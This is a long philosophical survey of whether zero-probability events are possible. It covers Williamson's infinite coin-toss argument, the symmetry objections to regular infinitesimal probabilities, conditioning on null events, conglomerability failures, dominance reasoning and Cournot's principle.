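3. H₁ and H₂ are alike in every qualitative respect. Each is an endless run of heads with the same coin at one-second intervals. If we match every toss in the first run with the toss after it, we get exactly the tosses in the second run. The only difference is that the second run starts a second later.
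4. Events that are alike in this way are equally probable, so P(H₁) = P(H₂).
5. If x is the probability of H₁, then x = x/2, so x = 0.

The last step also holds for hyperreal numbers, because they follow the same rules of arithmetic as real numbers. Half of a positive infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal, and only zero equals its own half. So the argument rules out the infinitesimal probability that the earlier bound of 1/2ⁿ allowed, again without using countable additivity.

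Step 2 assumes that the first toss is independent of an event that depends on infinitely many later tosses. This is slightly stronger than the product rule for finite sets of tosses, but Williamson's main opponents accept it and object to steps 3 and 4 instead. It also holds in the infinitesimal model, where an endless run of heads has probability ε if it starts at the first toss and 2ε if it starts at the second.

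The equality in step 4 has to come from the likeness of the two events. Independence would seem to give it too, since both events would then have the same probability, 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × …, but Parker (2018) points out in *Symmetry arguments against regular probability* that this begs the question. It assumes that the probabilities of the separate tosses determine the probability of an infinite combination of them, which Hofweber, for one, denies.

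Williamson makes the likeness more vivid by adding a second, identical coin. Starting with the first coin's second toss, the two are tossed simultaneously. Let H* be the event that every toss of the second coin is heads. H* is as probable as H₁, because the coins are the same and it shouldn't matter when a run starts. H* is also as probable as H₂, because the two runs happen at the same time and the first coin's earlier toss is irrelevant. So H₁ and H₂ are equally probable, and anyone who disagrees has to say which comparison is wrong.

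### The same argument without numbers

The argument also works if we only rank events as more or less probable, without giving them numbers. The standard axioms for such rankings include a cancelling rule. If C can't happen together with A or with B, then "A or C" and "B or C" rank in the same order as A and B.

Let K be the event that the first toss is tails and every later toss is heads. Then H₂ is the event "K or H₁". If H₂ and H₁ are equally probable, "K or H₁" is exactly as probable as "the impossible event or H₁", which is just H₁. Cancelling H₁ from both sides makes K exactly as probable as the impossible event. But K could happen, so regularity fails in its comparative form too.

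Haverkamp and Schulz (2012), in *A Note on Comparative Probability*, weaken the axioms so that regularity is consistent with the essential feature of Williamson's example. This requires dropping the cancelling rule, which can't hold if K ranks above the impossible event while H₁ and H₂ rank equally. Adding K to H₁ then doesn't change its rank, much as adding one guest to infinitely many doesn't change the number of guests. No numerical probability, even a hyperreal one, behaves this way, because adding a positive number always gives a larger number.

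Even if we accept that all these probabilities are zero, a puzzle remains. One ticket wins a prize if H₁ happens, and another wins the same prize if H₂ happens. The ticket on H₂ seems better, because it wins whenever the ticket on H₁ does and also wins on K. A third ticket, for the same prize on H*, seems to be worth the same as the ticket on H₁, since only the starting time differs, and the same as the ticket on H₂, since the coins land side by side. All three tickets should then be worth the same, yet we would rather have the one on H₂ than the one on H₁.

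If the probabilities are zero, the tickets have equal expected winnings, but the preference for the ticket on H₂ over the one on H₁ remains. This preference can be treated as a tie-breaker that applies only when one ticket wins whenever the other does. The ticket on H* is then neither better nor worse than the other two, nor exactly as good as either. Easwaran's comparison by conditional probabilities also favours H₂, since H₁ has probability only 1/2 given H₂.

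### Why should like events be equally probable?

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Parker supports this step for chances with the premises that the laws of physics are the same at every place and time, and that an event's chance depends only on those laws and on the local qualitative circumstances. It follows that two events have the same chance if they differ only in where and when they would happen. A principle of Lewis's, that people who know an event's chance should match their credence to it, extends this to credence.

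Both premises can be doubted, and Hofweber rejects the second. But physics has relied on laws that don't change with time, and if two experiments turn out differently, we look for a difference between them other than the date. Parker thinks the general arguments for regularity are too weak to justify rejecting either premise.

In 2008 Ruth Weintraub replied that the events aren't alike. The tosses in the later run are a proper part of those in the earlier one, and so are the times at which they happen. This could explain why the probabilities differ. Adding a second coin doesn't avoid the problem, because its tosses also take up only part of the time that the first coin's do. On this view, H* is comparable to H₂, and comparing it to H₁ is a mistake.

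The reply makes a coin's starting time matter a great deal. Suppose the second coin's first toss happens at the same time as the first coin's eleventh. If H* is matched with "all heads from toss 11", its probability is 1,024ε. If the second coin had started at the same time as the first, the probability would have been ε. Nothing about the coin or the tossing has changed except the starting time. An earlier paper, Parker's *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* (2012), argues that this counts against Weintraub even if being part of a longer series is a physical difference, because the whole difference comes from starting later. A difference in duration often matters, as when one rod spends longer in a fire than another, but by the usual standard neither run of tosses is shorter, since both go on for ever.

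### Does a shift change the event?

Howson also denied that the events are alike, but for a different reason. As sets of sequences, H₁ has one member, HHHH…, while H₂ has two, HHHH… and THHH…, so they can't have the same structure.

Parker answers that Williamson was comparing physical happenings, not the sets that represent them. The matching in step 3 pairs tosses with tosses. H₂ can happen with either result on the first toss, but that doesn't make the first toss part of H₂. Similarly, winning the lottery today is compatible with having tuna for lunch or not having it, but lunch isn't part of winning. The contrast between one sequence and two also depends on there being a first toss. If the coin has also been tossed once a second through an infinite past, "all heads from toss 1" and "all heads from toss 2" both contain uncountably many sequences, and the first event still has half the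 probability of the second.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, grants that the argument has a sound intuition behind it. The chance of a given ten-toss pattern immediately after toss n, for example, is the same for every n. Mathematicians call the general idea shift-invariance. It requires an event's probability to stay the same when its conditions are applied one toss later and the first toss is left unrestricted. Shifting H₁ in this way gives H₂.

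The standard probability for a fair coin is shift-invariant, and H₁ and H₂ cause no trouble because both have probability zero. A probability that gives every sequence the same positive infinitesimal can't be shift-invariant, since it makes H₂ twice as probable as H₁. Howson concludes that shift-invariance, rather than regularity, fails with infinitesimals. In a second paper from 2019, *A Better Way of Framing Williamson's Coin-Tossing Argument*, he maintains that the argument still fails if we restate it in terms of shifts.

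He also says Williamson's argument was refuted before it was published. In 1969, Allen Bernstein and Frank Wattenberg constructed a regular hyperreal probability for a random point between 0 and 1, and their construction carries over to fair, independent tosses. This proves that regularity is consistent with fairness and independence. But Williamson also relied on the premise that like events are equally probable, and a model in which that premise is false doesn't refute his argument.

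Howson argues more convincingly that the failure is very small. H₁ and H₂ differ in probability by an infinitesimal ε, which no experiment could detect. Events that depend on finitely many tosses can keep their exact symmetry. For example, HHT has probability 1/8 whether it starts at toss 1 or toss 2. Howson regards an infinitesimal error as more than acceptable in an empirical theory. But anyone who tolerates errors of this size has no reason to object to the standard theory, whose value for H₁ is also off by at most an infinitesimal. Howson might not have minded this conclusion, since he thought good arguments for regularity were scarce and called Lewis's remark about zero chance "simply bluster".

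### One model or two?

Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers accept the unequal infinitesimals and think Williamson confused two models. If we number the tosses from the start of the first run, H₁ has probability ε and H₂ has probability 2ε. Numbering them from the start of the second run instead gives H₂ probability ε. So H₁ under the first numbering is as probable as H₂ under the second. But step 5 requires them to be equally probable under a single numbering, which doesn't follow.

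They illustrate the supposed mistake with an infinite lottery. Let x be the probability that a given ticket wins. If we take one ticket out of the urn, each of the others seems to have probability x/(1 − x), because the remaining probabilities must again add to one. But the urn looks unchanged, with infinitely many tickets, so each ticket's probability should still be x. The two values are equal only if x is zero. Benci and his co-authors answer that x and x/(1 − x) belong to one way of labelling the tickets, while the claim that nothing has changed relies on relabelling them.

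Parker finds a different fault in the lottery argument. Dividing by 1 − x is correct if we learn that a ticket didn't win, or if we draw again whenever it does. But physically removing the ticket creates a new lottery, and without countable additivity no general rule determines how the other tickets' chances change. The coin argument avoids this problem because H₁ and H₂ belong to the same series of tosses and nothing is removed.

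As for the charge of confusion, Williamson never changed the numbering. His premise is that any accurate model makes H₁ and H₂ equally probable. If that is true, a model that assigns them ε and 2ε is inaccurate. Renumbering only shifts the problem to later tosses. If the count starts at the second toss, "all heads from toss 3" is twice as probable as "all heads from toss 2".

Benci and his co-authors can retreat to a more modest view of models. They write that with infinitely many outcomes, different labellings can lead to different probabilities, so that "our models can only track physical chance in a mediated way". That is reasonable for a tool for calculation, but harder to combine with the original motive for infinitesimals, which was that a real chance of zero is no chance at all. If the coin has a definite chance of landing heads for ever, that chance can't depend on which toss we call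 the first.

### A coin with a last toss

Bottazzi and Katz examine an earlier step, the description of the experiment. Williamson's matching pairs each toss with the next one, so it works only if every toss has a successor. Every toss does if we label the tosses with ordinary whole numbers, but if we model a vast number of tosses by an infinite hyperreal whole number M, toss M is the last and has no successor.

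With M tosses, the two runs have different lengths, and we can see where the second-coin argument goes wrong.

| Run of heads | Tosses in the run | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First coin, from toss 1 | M | 1/2ᴹ |
| First coin, from toss 2 | M − 1 | 1/2ᴹ⁻¹ |
| Second coin, stopping with the first | M − 1 | 1/2ᴹ⁻¹ |
| Second coin, stopping one second later | M | 1/2ᴹ |

If the second coin stops with the first, its run matches the first coin's later run toss for toss but is one toss shorter than the first coin's full run. If it goes on for another second, its run is as long as the full run but one toss longer than the later run. Either way, one of Williamson's comparisons fails because the two runs differ in length. For M = 10, the longer run would have probability 1/1,024 and the shorter 1/512, which is unsurprising. In this model, runs of equal length are equally probable whenever they start.

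This reply gives up less symmetry than any of the others, but it replaces Williamson's experiment with a different one. Bottazzi and Katz recognize this when they note that "infinitely many times at one second intervals" can't describe M tosses. They think Williamson and Parker have assumed the structure of the ordinary whole numbers without arguing that a vast number of tosses must have it. That would be a fair complaint if the conclusion were about real coins, but the question here is about a run in which every toss has a successor. The M-toss model assigns no hyperreal probability to heads throughout such a run.

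### Turning a circle

Parker's symmetry arguments don't involve endless time. The simplest, which Bernstein and Wattenberg, Martin Barrett, and Pruss have also discussed, needs only one random point on a circle.

Mark a point p₀ on the circle. Turn it anticlockwise through one radian, about 57 degrees, to get p₁, turn p₁ through another radian to get p₂, and so on. No point ever comes up twice, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Let C₀ be the set of all these points, and C₁ the same set without p₀. Rotating C₀ by one radian gives exactly C₁. If rotation doesn't affect probability, the two sets are equally probable. But by finite additivity

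P(C₀) = P(p₀) + P(C₁),

so p₀ has probability zero. Here, too, it makes no difference whether the values are real or hyperreal.

A defender of regularity may say that C₀ is obviously more probable, since it contains everything in C₁ and one more point. Parker therefore looks for sets that don't overlap. Suppose a number is chosen at random from 0 up to but not including 1. Starting at 0 and repeatedly adding √2 − 1 (about 0.414), subtracting 1 whenever the total reaches 1, gives 0, 0.414, 0.828, 0.243, 0.657 and so on. These numbers never repeat, and together they form a set X. Adding √2 − 1 to every member of X in the same way gives X without 0, so under regularity the shifted set is less probable than X.

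Cutting the interval at 1/3, 0.586 and 2/3 divides X into four pieces. The shift moves the two left-hand pieces 0.414 to the right and the two right-hand pieces 0.586 to the left. No piece overlaps its shifted copy. But the four copies together are less probable than the four pieces together, so at least one piece differs in probability from its copy. That piece and its copy have the same shape, and neither is part of the other, so Weintraub's explanation doesn't apply. The same problem arises with mirror images, because two reflections can produce any shift along a line.

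The objection that the argument mixes up models fails here too, because a single probability function covers all the sets. Defenders of regularity still have a few possible answers. One is to deny that any device could be perfectly symmetric. Parker admits that real dart throws presumably aren't, and that nobody has found an uncontroversial physical example. One candidate, the exact moment at which a pair of particles appears in a vacuum, relies on a disputed picture of quantum physics. But defenders of regularity have to hold that a perfectly symmetric device is impossible, not just that nobody has built one. That is an odd position for people who introduced infinitesimals to make sense of a fair infinite lottery, which is at least as far from anything we could build.

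Bottazzi and Katz answer that a fair spinner needn't be symmetric under every rotation. In their kind of model, the spinner has an infinite whole number M of evenly spaced stopping points, each with probability 1/M. Turning the circle by a whole number of steps preserves the number of points in a set, and therefore its probability. An exact radian isn't a whole number of steps, so Parker's rotation doesn't take stopping points to stopping points. If we use the nearest whole number of steps instead, p₀ returns to itself after at most M turns, so the complete set of its positions rotates onto itself and no point drops out. The model keeps regularity and a good deal of symmetry, but it must exclude most of the rotations that geometry allows.

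A more cautious defender of regularity could give it up for perfectly symmetric devices and keep it for the rest. Parker finds this unstable, because if each point on a perfect spinner has probability exactly zero, it is hard to see why a slight imbalance should make all those probabilities positive.

### Which premise to give up

| Who | Premise rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson and Parker | Only impossible events have probability zero | Unconditional probability no longer separates an endless run of heads from a contradiction |
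| Weintraub | The two runs are alike (step 3) | Starting a run later makes it more probable |
| Howson | A shift never changes a probability (step 4) | A basic symmetry of repeated trials holds only approximately |
| Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers | Like events are equally probable within one model (step 4) | Probabilities depend on how we label the outcomes |
| Hofweber | Laws and local circumstances fix chances (support for step 4) | An event's chance depends on its wider context |
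| Bottazzi and Katz | Every toss has a successor | The endless run drops out of the model |
| Haverkamp and Schulz | The standard comparative axioms | Adding a possible event can leave a ranking unchanged |

For chances, Williamson's view seems to have the smallest drawback. Easwaran's two rules can still rank a possible event of probability zero above an impossible one, while nothing comparable makes up for a chance that changes with the starting time. The case for Williamson's view is weaker for credence. A person with equivalent evidence about two events has a reason to be equally confident in them, but a person who prefers the ticket on H₂ also has a reason to be slightly more confident in H₂.

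### What the argument leaves open

Swapping heads and tails in the halving argument shows that endless tails has probability zero. Every other sequence with finitely many heads is a finite string of n results followed by endless tails. Its probability is 1/2ⁿ times the probability of endless tails from toss n + 1, which is also zero by step 4. So Williamson's premises imply that each sequence with finitely many heads has probability exactly zero.

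They don't give zero to the event that contains all those sequences, which is getting only finitely many heads. Getting finitely many heads from toss 1 onward is the same event as getting finitely many from toss 2 onward, because one more head can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The two probabilities are therefore equal, but there is no halving, since the event can happen whether the first toss lands heads or tails. If its probability is x, it happens with heads first with probability x/2 and with tails first with probability x/2, so x = x/2 + x/2, which is true of every number.

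De Finetti's coin confirms that the premises can't settle the question. Its first toss is fair and independent of everything that follows. Dropping that toss moves the last head from toss N to toss N − 1, and we can choose the infinite lottery so that this shift never changes an event's probability. The coin then has the independence that step 2 needs. Each individual sequence has probability zero, but the coin almost surely lands heads only finitely many times.

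We might also require that swapping heads and tails on every toss leaves all probabilities unchanged. Finitely many heads would then be as probable as finitely many tails, and since these can't both happen, neither could have a probability above 1/2. An even mixture of de Finetti's coin and the same coin with heads and tails swapped gives each a probability of exactly 1/2.

Countable additivity makes the probability of "finitely many heads" zero, and so does Howson's weaker rule that a countable union of null events is null. A stronger symmetry would make it zero or infinitesimal. Suppose that we could swap heads and tails on any infinite set of tosses without changing a probability. Swapping on every second toss turns "eventually all tails", which is the same event as "finitely many heads", into "eventually alternating". Swapping on every third toss gives another pattern, and so on. These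 events are equally probable and no two can happen together, so each has probability at most 1/n for every n. But this symmetry is a much stronger assumption than Williamson's, because a run that ends in tails forever and a run that alternates forever are not alike in every qualitative respect.

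## What should be expected if an event of probability zero happens?

Suppose a reliable source tells you that a fair coin, tossed forever, will land heads only finitely many times. How likely is it that the first toss is heads? The usual formula for conditional probability,

P(A given B) = P(A and B)/P(B),

gives 0/0. But the question seems to have an answer. Reversing the first toss, from heads to tails or from tails to heads, never changes whether the number of heads is finite. The news therefore favours neither result, which suggests a probability of 1/2.

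### Is there anything to calculate?

One response is that conditional probability is that ratio by definition, so it is undefined when the denominator is zero. Hájek disagrees, because people judged how likely one thing is given another long before the formula existed. The formula is therefore an analysis of an existing concept and could be wrong. He thinks it fails in the simplest cases. Given that the coin lands heads forever, the probability that it lands heads forever is surely 1, but the formula gives 0/0. Similarly, a random point on the Earth's surface lies on the equator with probability zero, but given that it does, it lies in the western hemisphere with probability 1/2.

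The ratio formula can fail even when nothing has probability zero. Given that Joe tosses a fair coin, it lands heads with probability 1/2. You can know this without assigning any probability to Joe's tossing it, and then the formula's denominator is undefined. Hájek concludes that the ratio only constrains the conditional probability, which must equal it when both probabilities exist and the denominator is positive.

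We might try to rescue the formula with limits. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms of Bayesian inference* (2026) describes the usual attempt, which approximates the null event by a shrinking series of events with positive probability and takes the limit of the ratios. The trouble is that different series can have different limits. Take the event that every toss after the first is tails, which contains only the sequences HTTT… and TTTT…. Here are two ways to approximate it:

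- The n tosses after the first are all tails. Given this, the first toss is heads with probability 1/2 for every n.
- The coin lands either heads followed by n tails, or tails followed by n + 1 tails. The first alternative is twice as probable as the second, so the first toss is heads with probability 2/3 for every n.

Both series shrink to the same two sequences. Hájek makes the same point with strips around the equator that are wide in the west and narrow in the east.

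For finitely many heads, we can't even begin with finite-horizon events, because the only one that contains it is the certain event.

### Conditional probability as the basic notion

Hájek's own remedy is to start with conditional probabilities and treat an unconditional probability as one conditional on the certain event. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi developed theories of this kind, and so did Dubins (1975), in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations*. In Dubins's version, every nonempty event B has its own finitely additive probability P(· given B), which gives B itself probability 1. These probabilities must also satisfy a multiplication rule:

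P(A and B given C) = P(A given C) × P(B given A and C).

If C is the certain event and A has positive probability, the rule is the ratio formula. If A has probability zero, both sides are zero, so the rule does not determine P(B given A).

So the axioms allow the first toss to have any probability from 0 to 1 of being heads, given finitely many heads. To get 1/2, we need to add that reversing tosses doesn't affect probabilities. Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries*, shows that such additions are consistent exactly when no event is "paradoxical". An event is paradoxical if it contains two separate parts, each of which we can cut into finitely many pieces and rearrange by the symmetries to form the whole event. A solid ball is paradoxical in this sense, by the Banach–Tarski theorem. No event is paradoxical if the order in which we apply the symmetries makes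 no difference. The order makes no difference for reversals, even reversals of infinitely many tosses at once. A system of conditional probabilities can therefore be unchanged by every reversal and still agree with the standard probability wherever that exists.

But a conditional probability that respects reversals can't also respect shifts. In *Popper functions and infinite sequences*, Pruss (2013) raises a problem like Williamson's for a coin with an infinite past as well as an infinite future. Suppose there are no heads after toss 0. By reversal, toss 0 is tails with probability 1/2. Now shift the event one toss earlier, to "no heads after toss −1". This happens exactly when there are no heads after toss 0 and toss 0 is also tails. If shifting an event doesn't change its probability, toss 0 must be tails with probability 1. From here on, "symmetric" conditional probabilities are those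 that respect reversals.

### Conditioning on a partition

Kolmogorov's remedy keeps unconditional probability as the basic notion and conditions on a whole partition at once. It assigns each cell a value for the conditional probability of A. For any event B made up of cells, the integral of these values over B with respect to P must equal P(A and B).

If we divide all sequences of tosses into those with finitely many heads and those with infinitely many, the first cell has probability zero and contributes nothing to any average. The averaging condition therefore doesn't restrict the probabilities conditional on that cell. Given finitely many heads, the probability that the first toss is heads could be 1/2 or 0.9. Even the probability of finitely many heads, given finitely many heads, could be zero. Bungert and Wacker (2020), in *The lion in the attic*, note that almost any probability can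 serve as the conditional probability given a null event if we ignore the restriction to conditioning events of positive probability.

The method is more informative for partitions into uncountably many null cells, because the values can then be changed only on a null set of cells. There is often a natural choice for every cell, such as one that varies smoothly. But the same event can be a cell in several partitions, which leads to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The best-known example is a random point on a sphere, which *The axiomatic melting pot* describes using the Earth's circles. Given that the point lies on the equator, it is uniformly distributed along the equator. Given that it lies on a particular meridian, it is not uniformly distributed along the meridian, because the strip between two neighbouring meridians narrows towards the poles. Half the probability lies within 30 degrees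 of the equator, compared with a third under a uniform distribution. But an equator and a full circle of longitude are both great circles, and we can turn either into the other by redrawing the map.

*A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) gives an example with two independent quantities, X and Y, that both follow the standard bell curve. Suppose we learn that they are equal. The textbook method gives different probabilities for X depending on how we describe this event. If we describe it as X − Y = 0, values of X near 0 are the most probable, but if we describe it as X/Y = 1, the probability density of X at 0 is zero.

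According to Shafer and Vovk, Kolmogorov concluded that we can't condition on an isolated null event. Borel instead asked for a description of the measurement realistic enough to replace the null cells with cells of positive probability. On the globe, an instrument that records longitude to the nearest degree would justify the answer for meridians. No such instrument could show that an infinite sequence of tosses contains only finitely many heads, because no finite record of tosses brings us any closer to knowing this.

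### Infinitesimals

If every possible event has a positive probability, the ratio formula for conditional probability always works. In the coin model of Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers, each special finite set contains every possible string of n results followed by the same endings. Exactly half of its sequences with finitely many heads therefore start with heads. So given finitely many heads, the probability that the first toss is heads is 1/2, whether the probability of finitely many heads is infinitesimal or almost one.

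Hájek doesn't think infinitesimals make the ratio work, because they depend on an ultrafilter that nobody can specify in full. Sometimes the answer is the same for every ultrafilter, as it is for the first toss, but not always. For example, given exactly one head, the probability that it comes at an odd-numbered toss depends on the ultrafilter.

### Given exactly one head

Suppose we learn that the coin lands heads exactly once in infinitely many tosses. Reversing the outcomes of tosses 3 and 8 turns a sequence whose only head is at toss 3 into one whose only head is at toss 8. If conditional probabilities are symmetric, these two positions are equally probable, and so are any other two. Since there are infinitely many positions, each must have probability zero if probabilities are real numbers.

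This is the fair infinite lottery. The standard probability for infinitely many tosses of a fair coin is countably additive, but once we learn that there is exactly one head, no countably additive probability can make every position for that head equally likely.

A random point on a circle leads to the same lottery. We can mark one point and every point reached from it by turning through a whole number of radians in either direction. A turn of one radian moves each marked point to the next, so the set as a whole is unchanged. Given that the random point is in this set, rotational symmetry makes all the set's members equally probable.

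Defenders of countable additivity therefore can't keep the infinite lottery out of the theory just by excluding it from the unconditional probabilities. They could follow Kolmogorov and refuse to condition on the event at all. They could also give up the symmetry, for instance by assigning probability 1/2ⁿ to the head coming at toss n. That assignment is countably additive, but nothing about the coin makes an early head more likely than a late one.

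Limits don't give an acceptable answer either. Trésor and Lukashchuk make conditioning unambiguous by adding a measure of distance to the model. They then favour outcomes close to the conditioning event and take the limit as the permitted distance shrinks. Suppose that two sequences of tosses are closer the longer they agree before their first difference, and that we condition on there being at most one head. At each stage, the favoured sequences have at most one head in a long opening stretch, and a head in that stretch is equally likely to be at any position. As the stretch grows, the probability of a head in the first million tosses goes to zero. The limit gives probability one to no heads at all, because a sequence whose only head comes very late is close to all tails. This limit is countably additive, but after learning only that there is at most one head, we become certain that there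 are none.

Their method requires a closed event, so it doesn't apply to finitely many heads, which no finite number of tosses could ever rule out.

### From k heads to finitely many

Now suppose we learn that there are exactly k heads, for some number k. All the tosses are again equally likely to be heads, because if two tosses have different results, reversing both swaps the results and leaves the total unchanged. If each toss is heads with probability p, the expected number of heads in the first n tosses is np. This can't exceed k, so p is at most k/n for every n, and is therefore zero.

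So given exactly 5 heads, or exactly a billion, the first toss is heads with probability zero. If we learn only that the number of heads is finite, we should assign probability 1/2 to heads on the first toss, although we know that learning the exact number, whatever it is, would reduce that probability to zero. This is a failure of conglomerability, because 1/2 lies outside the range of the probabilities conditional on the exact number of heads.

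The gap can be even wider. Given finitely many heads, the probability of at least one head in the first ten tosses is 1,023/1,024, but given exactly k heads, that probability is zero for every k.

These numbers come from de Finetti's coin. Under symmetric conditional probabilities, learning that there are finitely many heads doesn't change the probability of any finite-horizon event, because reversals still make all strings of n results equally probable. It becomes certain that there are finitely many heads, but each possible position of the last head has probability zero. Someone who rejects de Finetti's probability as an initial opinion about a coin would still adopt one like it after learning that the coin lands heads only finitely often.

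The failure appears only after we condition on the null event. If we instead add the case of infinitely many heads to this partition as a further cell, the first toss is heads with probability 1/2 both in that cell and overall.

*The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1984) shows how large such failures can be. Every finitely additive probability is a weighted average of a countably additive one and a "purely finitely additive" one, which has no countably additive part. The failure can be no larger than the weight on the second part. Given finitely many heads, all the weight is on the second part, because the event contains only countably many sequences and each has probability zero. The limit is therefore 1, and we can make the gap as close to 1 as we like by looking at more opening tosses.

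### Three sequences to a cell

Conglomerability can also fail without first conditioning on a null event, even for the standard coin. *Nonconglomerability for Countably Additive Measures That Are Not κ-Additive*, published online by the same three authors in 2016, contains a theorem about countably additive probabilities that guarantees such failures in uncountable partitions. One example uses the same cells that Seidenfeld and colleagues applied to two unusual coins in their objection to the comparative principle. For every endless sequence s, one cell contains H followed by s, TH followed by s, and TT followed by s.

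We can turn any sequence into any other by reversing the tosses where they differ. Symmetric conditional probabilities therefore give the three members of a cell equal probability. Kolmogorov's method gives a different answer, because the sequence starts with H half the time, with TH a quarter of the time and with TT a quarter of the time, whatever the rest of the sequence is.

| Sequence in the cell | Symmetric conditional probability | Kolmogorov's method |
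|---|---|---|
| H followed by s | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| TH followed by s | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| TT followed by s | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Under the symmetric probabilities, the first toss is heads with probability 1/3 in every cell but 1/2 overall, so conglomerability fails. Kolmogorov's values average to 1/2, as they must, but they make one sequence twice as probable as another given that one of the two occurs, even though all sequences are alike under reversals. His values also depend on the partition. If we swap H and T throughout the construction, sequences that start with T get the higher probability instead.

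The symmetric values seem more natural when each null event is considered by itself. But if the cell represents what an observer learns from a procedure that reports s, Kolmogorov's values are better, because an observer who bets by them does well on average over the possible reports. An observer who bets at 1/3 would sell tickets on heads for too little, whatever the report.

### A free ticket

A free ticket that pays £1 million if the coin lands heads only finitely often raises the same problem as Hájek's free ticket on a dart. Its expected value is zero, so by expected value alone you should be indifferent between taking it and leaving it.

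According to the principle of weak dominance, you should take the ticket, because taking it weakly dominates refusing it. One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good in every outcome and better in at least one.

The same conflict arises with a set of bets. A person with symmetric conditional probabilities might pay 49p for a £1 ticket on heads at the first toss, with the deal called off unless there are finitely many heads. For each k, they might also sell a £1 ticket on heads at the first toss for 1p, with that deal called off unless there are exactly k heads. Each deal looks favourable on the supposition that it goes ahead. If there are finitely many heads, the payouts cancel and the person loses 48p. Otherwise no money changes hands. Refusing all the deals weakly dominates accepting them, although the expected loss is zero.

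Vallentyne (2000), in *Standard Decision Theory Corrected*, sides with dominance. He thinks expected utility is right whenever it ranks one option above another, but that some of its ties are infinitely small mistakes, and "infinitesimal errors are still errors". To correct them, he compares options on finite sets of outcomes. If one option is better on some finite set, and on every larger finite set that contains it, it is better overall. He develops this rule for lotteries over the whole numbers, but we can also apply it to a coin. The million-pound ticket has a positive expected value on any finite set of equally probable sequences that includes the all-tails sequence, so by this rule it is better than no ticket. The rule doesn't rank it against a ticket on finitely many tails, because we can always enlarge a finite set to favour either one.

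Vallentyne's view wouldn't justify paying a penny for the ticket, because paying already has lower expected utility than keeping the penny. Easwaran's tie-breaker leads to similar verdicts without correcting any probabilities.

In *Strict Dominance and Symmetry*, Pruss is more willing to give up weak dominance. Suppose one £1 ticket pays out on the set of points in Parker's circle argument, and another pays out on that set rotated by one radian, which is the same set without its starting point. The first ticket weakly dominates the second, but rotational symmetry requires indifference between them. Williamson's prize tickets raise the same conflict for coins. Pruss thinks little is lost by being indifferent here, because the tickets differ only in an outcome whose probability is zero or infinitesimal.

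But symmetry also conflicts with stronger principles that are harder to give up. Pruss considers a coin with an infinite past and future. He groups sequences that are shifts of one another and uses the axiom of choice to pick a representative from each group. Any sequence that doesn't repeat in a cycle is its representative shifted by some whole number of places m, which may be negative. A wager pays m/(1 + |m|) pounds on these sequences, which is always between −£1 and £1, and nothing on sequences that repeat. Renumbering the tosses by one place replaces m with m + 1, so the wager pays more on every sequence that doesn't repeat. Since only countably many sequences repeat, the renumbered wager is almost surely better, but someone who thinks that shifts make no difference has to be indifferent between the two.

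Ignoring events of probability zero doesn't remove this conflict, because here the wagers differ with probability one. Pruss argues that anyone persuaded by Williamson's halving argument has a reason to accept the shift symmetry, and so to reject even the principle that we should prefer a wager that pays more in every outcome.

Pruss (2022) considers doing this for infinite lotteries, by putting a price of zero on a wager that is certain to leave you better off. One such wager pays 1/n pounds if the coin's only head comes at toss n. Given exactly one head, the prize is always positive, but it is almost surely smaller than any given positive amount, so its expected value is zero. Pruss admits that indifference to such a prize may sound crazy, but compares it with the familiar view that a dollar for hitting the exact centre of a dartboard is worth nothing. The comparison is imperfect, because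 the dart player will almost surely get nothing, whereas the holder of the lottery prize is certain to get something. Pruss's alternative is to deny that fair infinite lotteries are possible.

*Strict Dominance and Symmetry* suggests the milder change of applying dominance only to wagers that somebody could carry out. This excludes the wager on shifts, because nobody can check which representative was picked. On a strict reading, it also excludes the million-pound ticket, since no finite number of tosses could show whether it had won.

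## What does a probability of zero tell someone watching the tosses?

Anyone watching a coin sees only finitely many tosses. Many mathematicians have relied on Cournot's principle to turn probabilities into predictions about what an observer will see. The principle is that an event of very small or zero probability will not happen on a single trial if it is named in advance. According to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), Jacob Bernoulli first formulated the idea in his 1713 book. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to say, in 1843, that probability theory can make predictions only through this principle.

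For example, by Hoeffding's bound, the share of heads in a million fair tosses differs from one half by 0.01 or more with probability below 1 in 10⁸⁶. Anyone who accepts the principle can flatly predict a share between 0.49 and 0.51. Cournot compared such improbable events to a heavy cone standing on its tip, which is mathematically possible but never happens. Shafer and Vovk report that Émile Borel later put numbers on "very small", treating a probability of 10⁻⁶ as negligible on the human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on the scale of the Earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. Those are roughly the probabilities that a fair coin's next 20, 50 or 166 tosses are all tails.

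Borel and his French colleagues regarded zero probability as an idealization of very small probability. Writers in German distinguished the two more sharply. Emanuel Czuber, in an influential textbook, rejected the principle that an event of very small probability will not happen, because such an event can still happen however small its probability. Yet mathematicians writing in German took a proof that a set has measure zero to show that it is impossible. The philosopher Johannes von Kries objected that Bernoulli's theorem shows only that a large deviation is as unlikely as, say, a long run of successes, and does not establish what will happen. His objection changes little in practice, since people act as if the deviation won't occur either way.

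### Why somebody has to name the event in advance

The principle is false without the condition about naming. Whatever string comes up in 100 tosses had probability 1/2¹⁰⁰, and *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) points out that events of very small probability happen all the time. If the tossing never ends, every sequence has probability zero. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009) warns that applying the principle literally to single histories could rule out all of them, "and thus any reality".

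A person who names a sequence has to commit to it before the tossing starts. It will probably be wrong within a toss or two, and the probability that it matches the first 20 tosses is below one in a million. But there are 1,048,576 strings of 20 results, so if that many people each pick a different one, somebody is certain to be right. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* therefore states the principle for a single event, chosen before the trial. Kolmogorov similarly warned in 1933 that we may be practically certain of each of a very large number of claims without being practically certain that they are all true.

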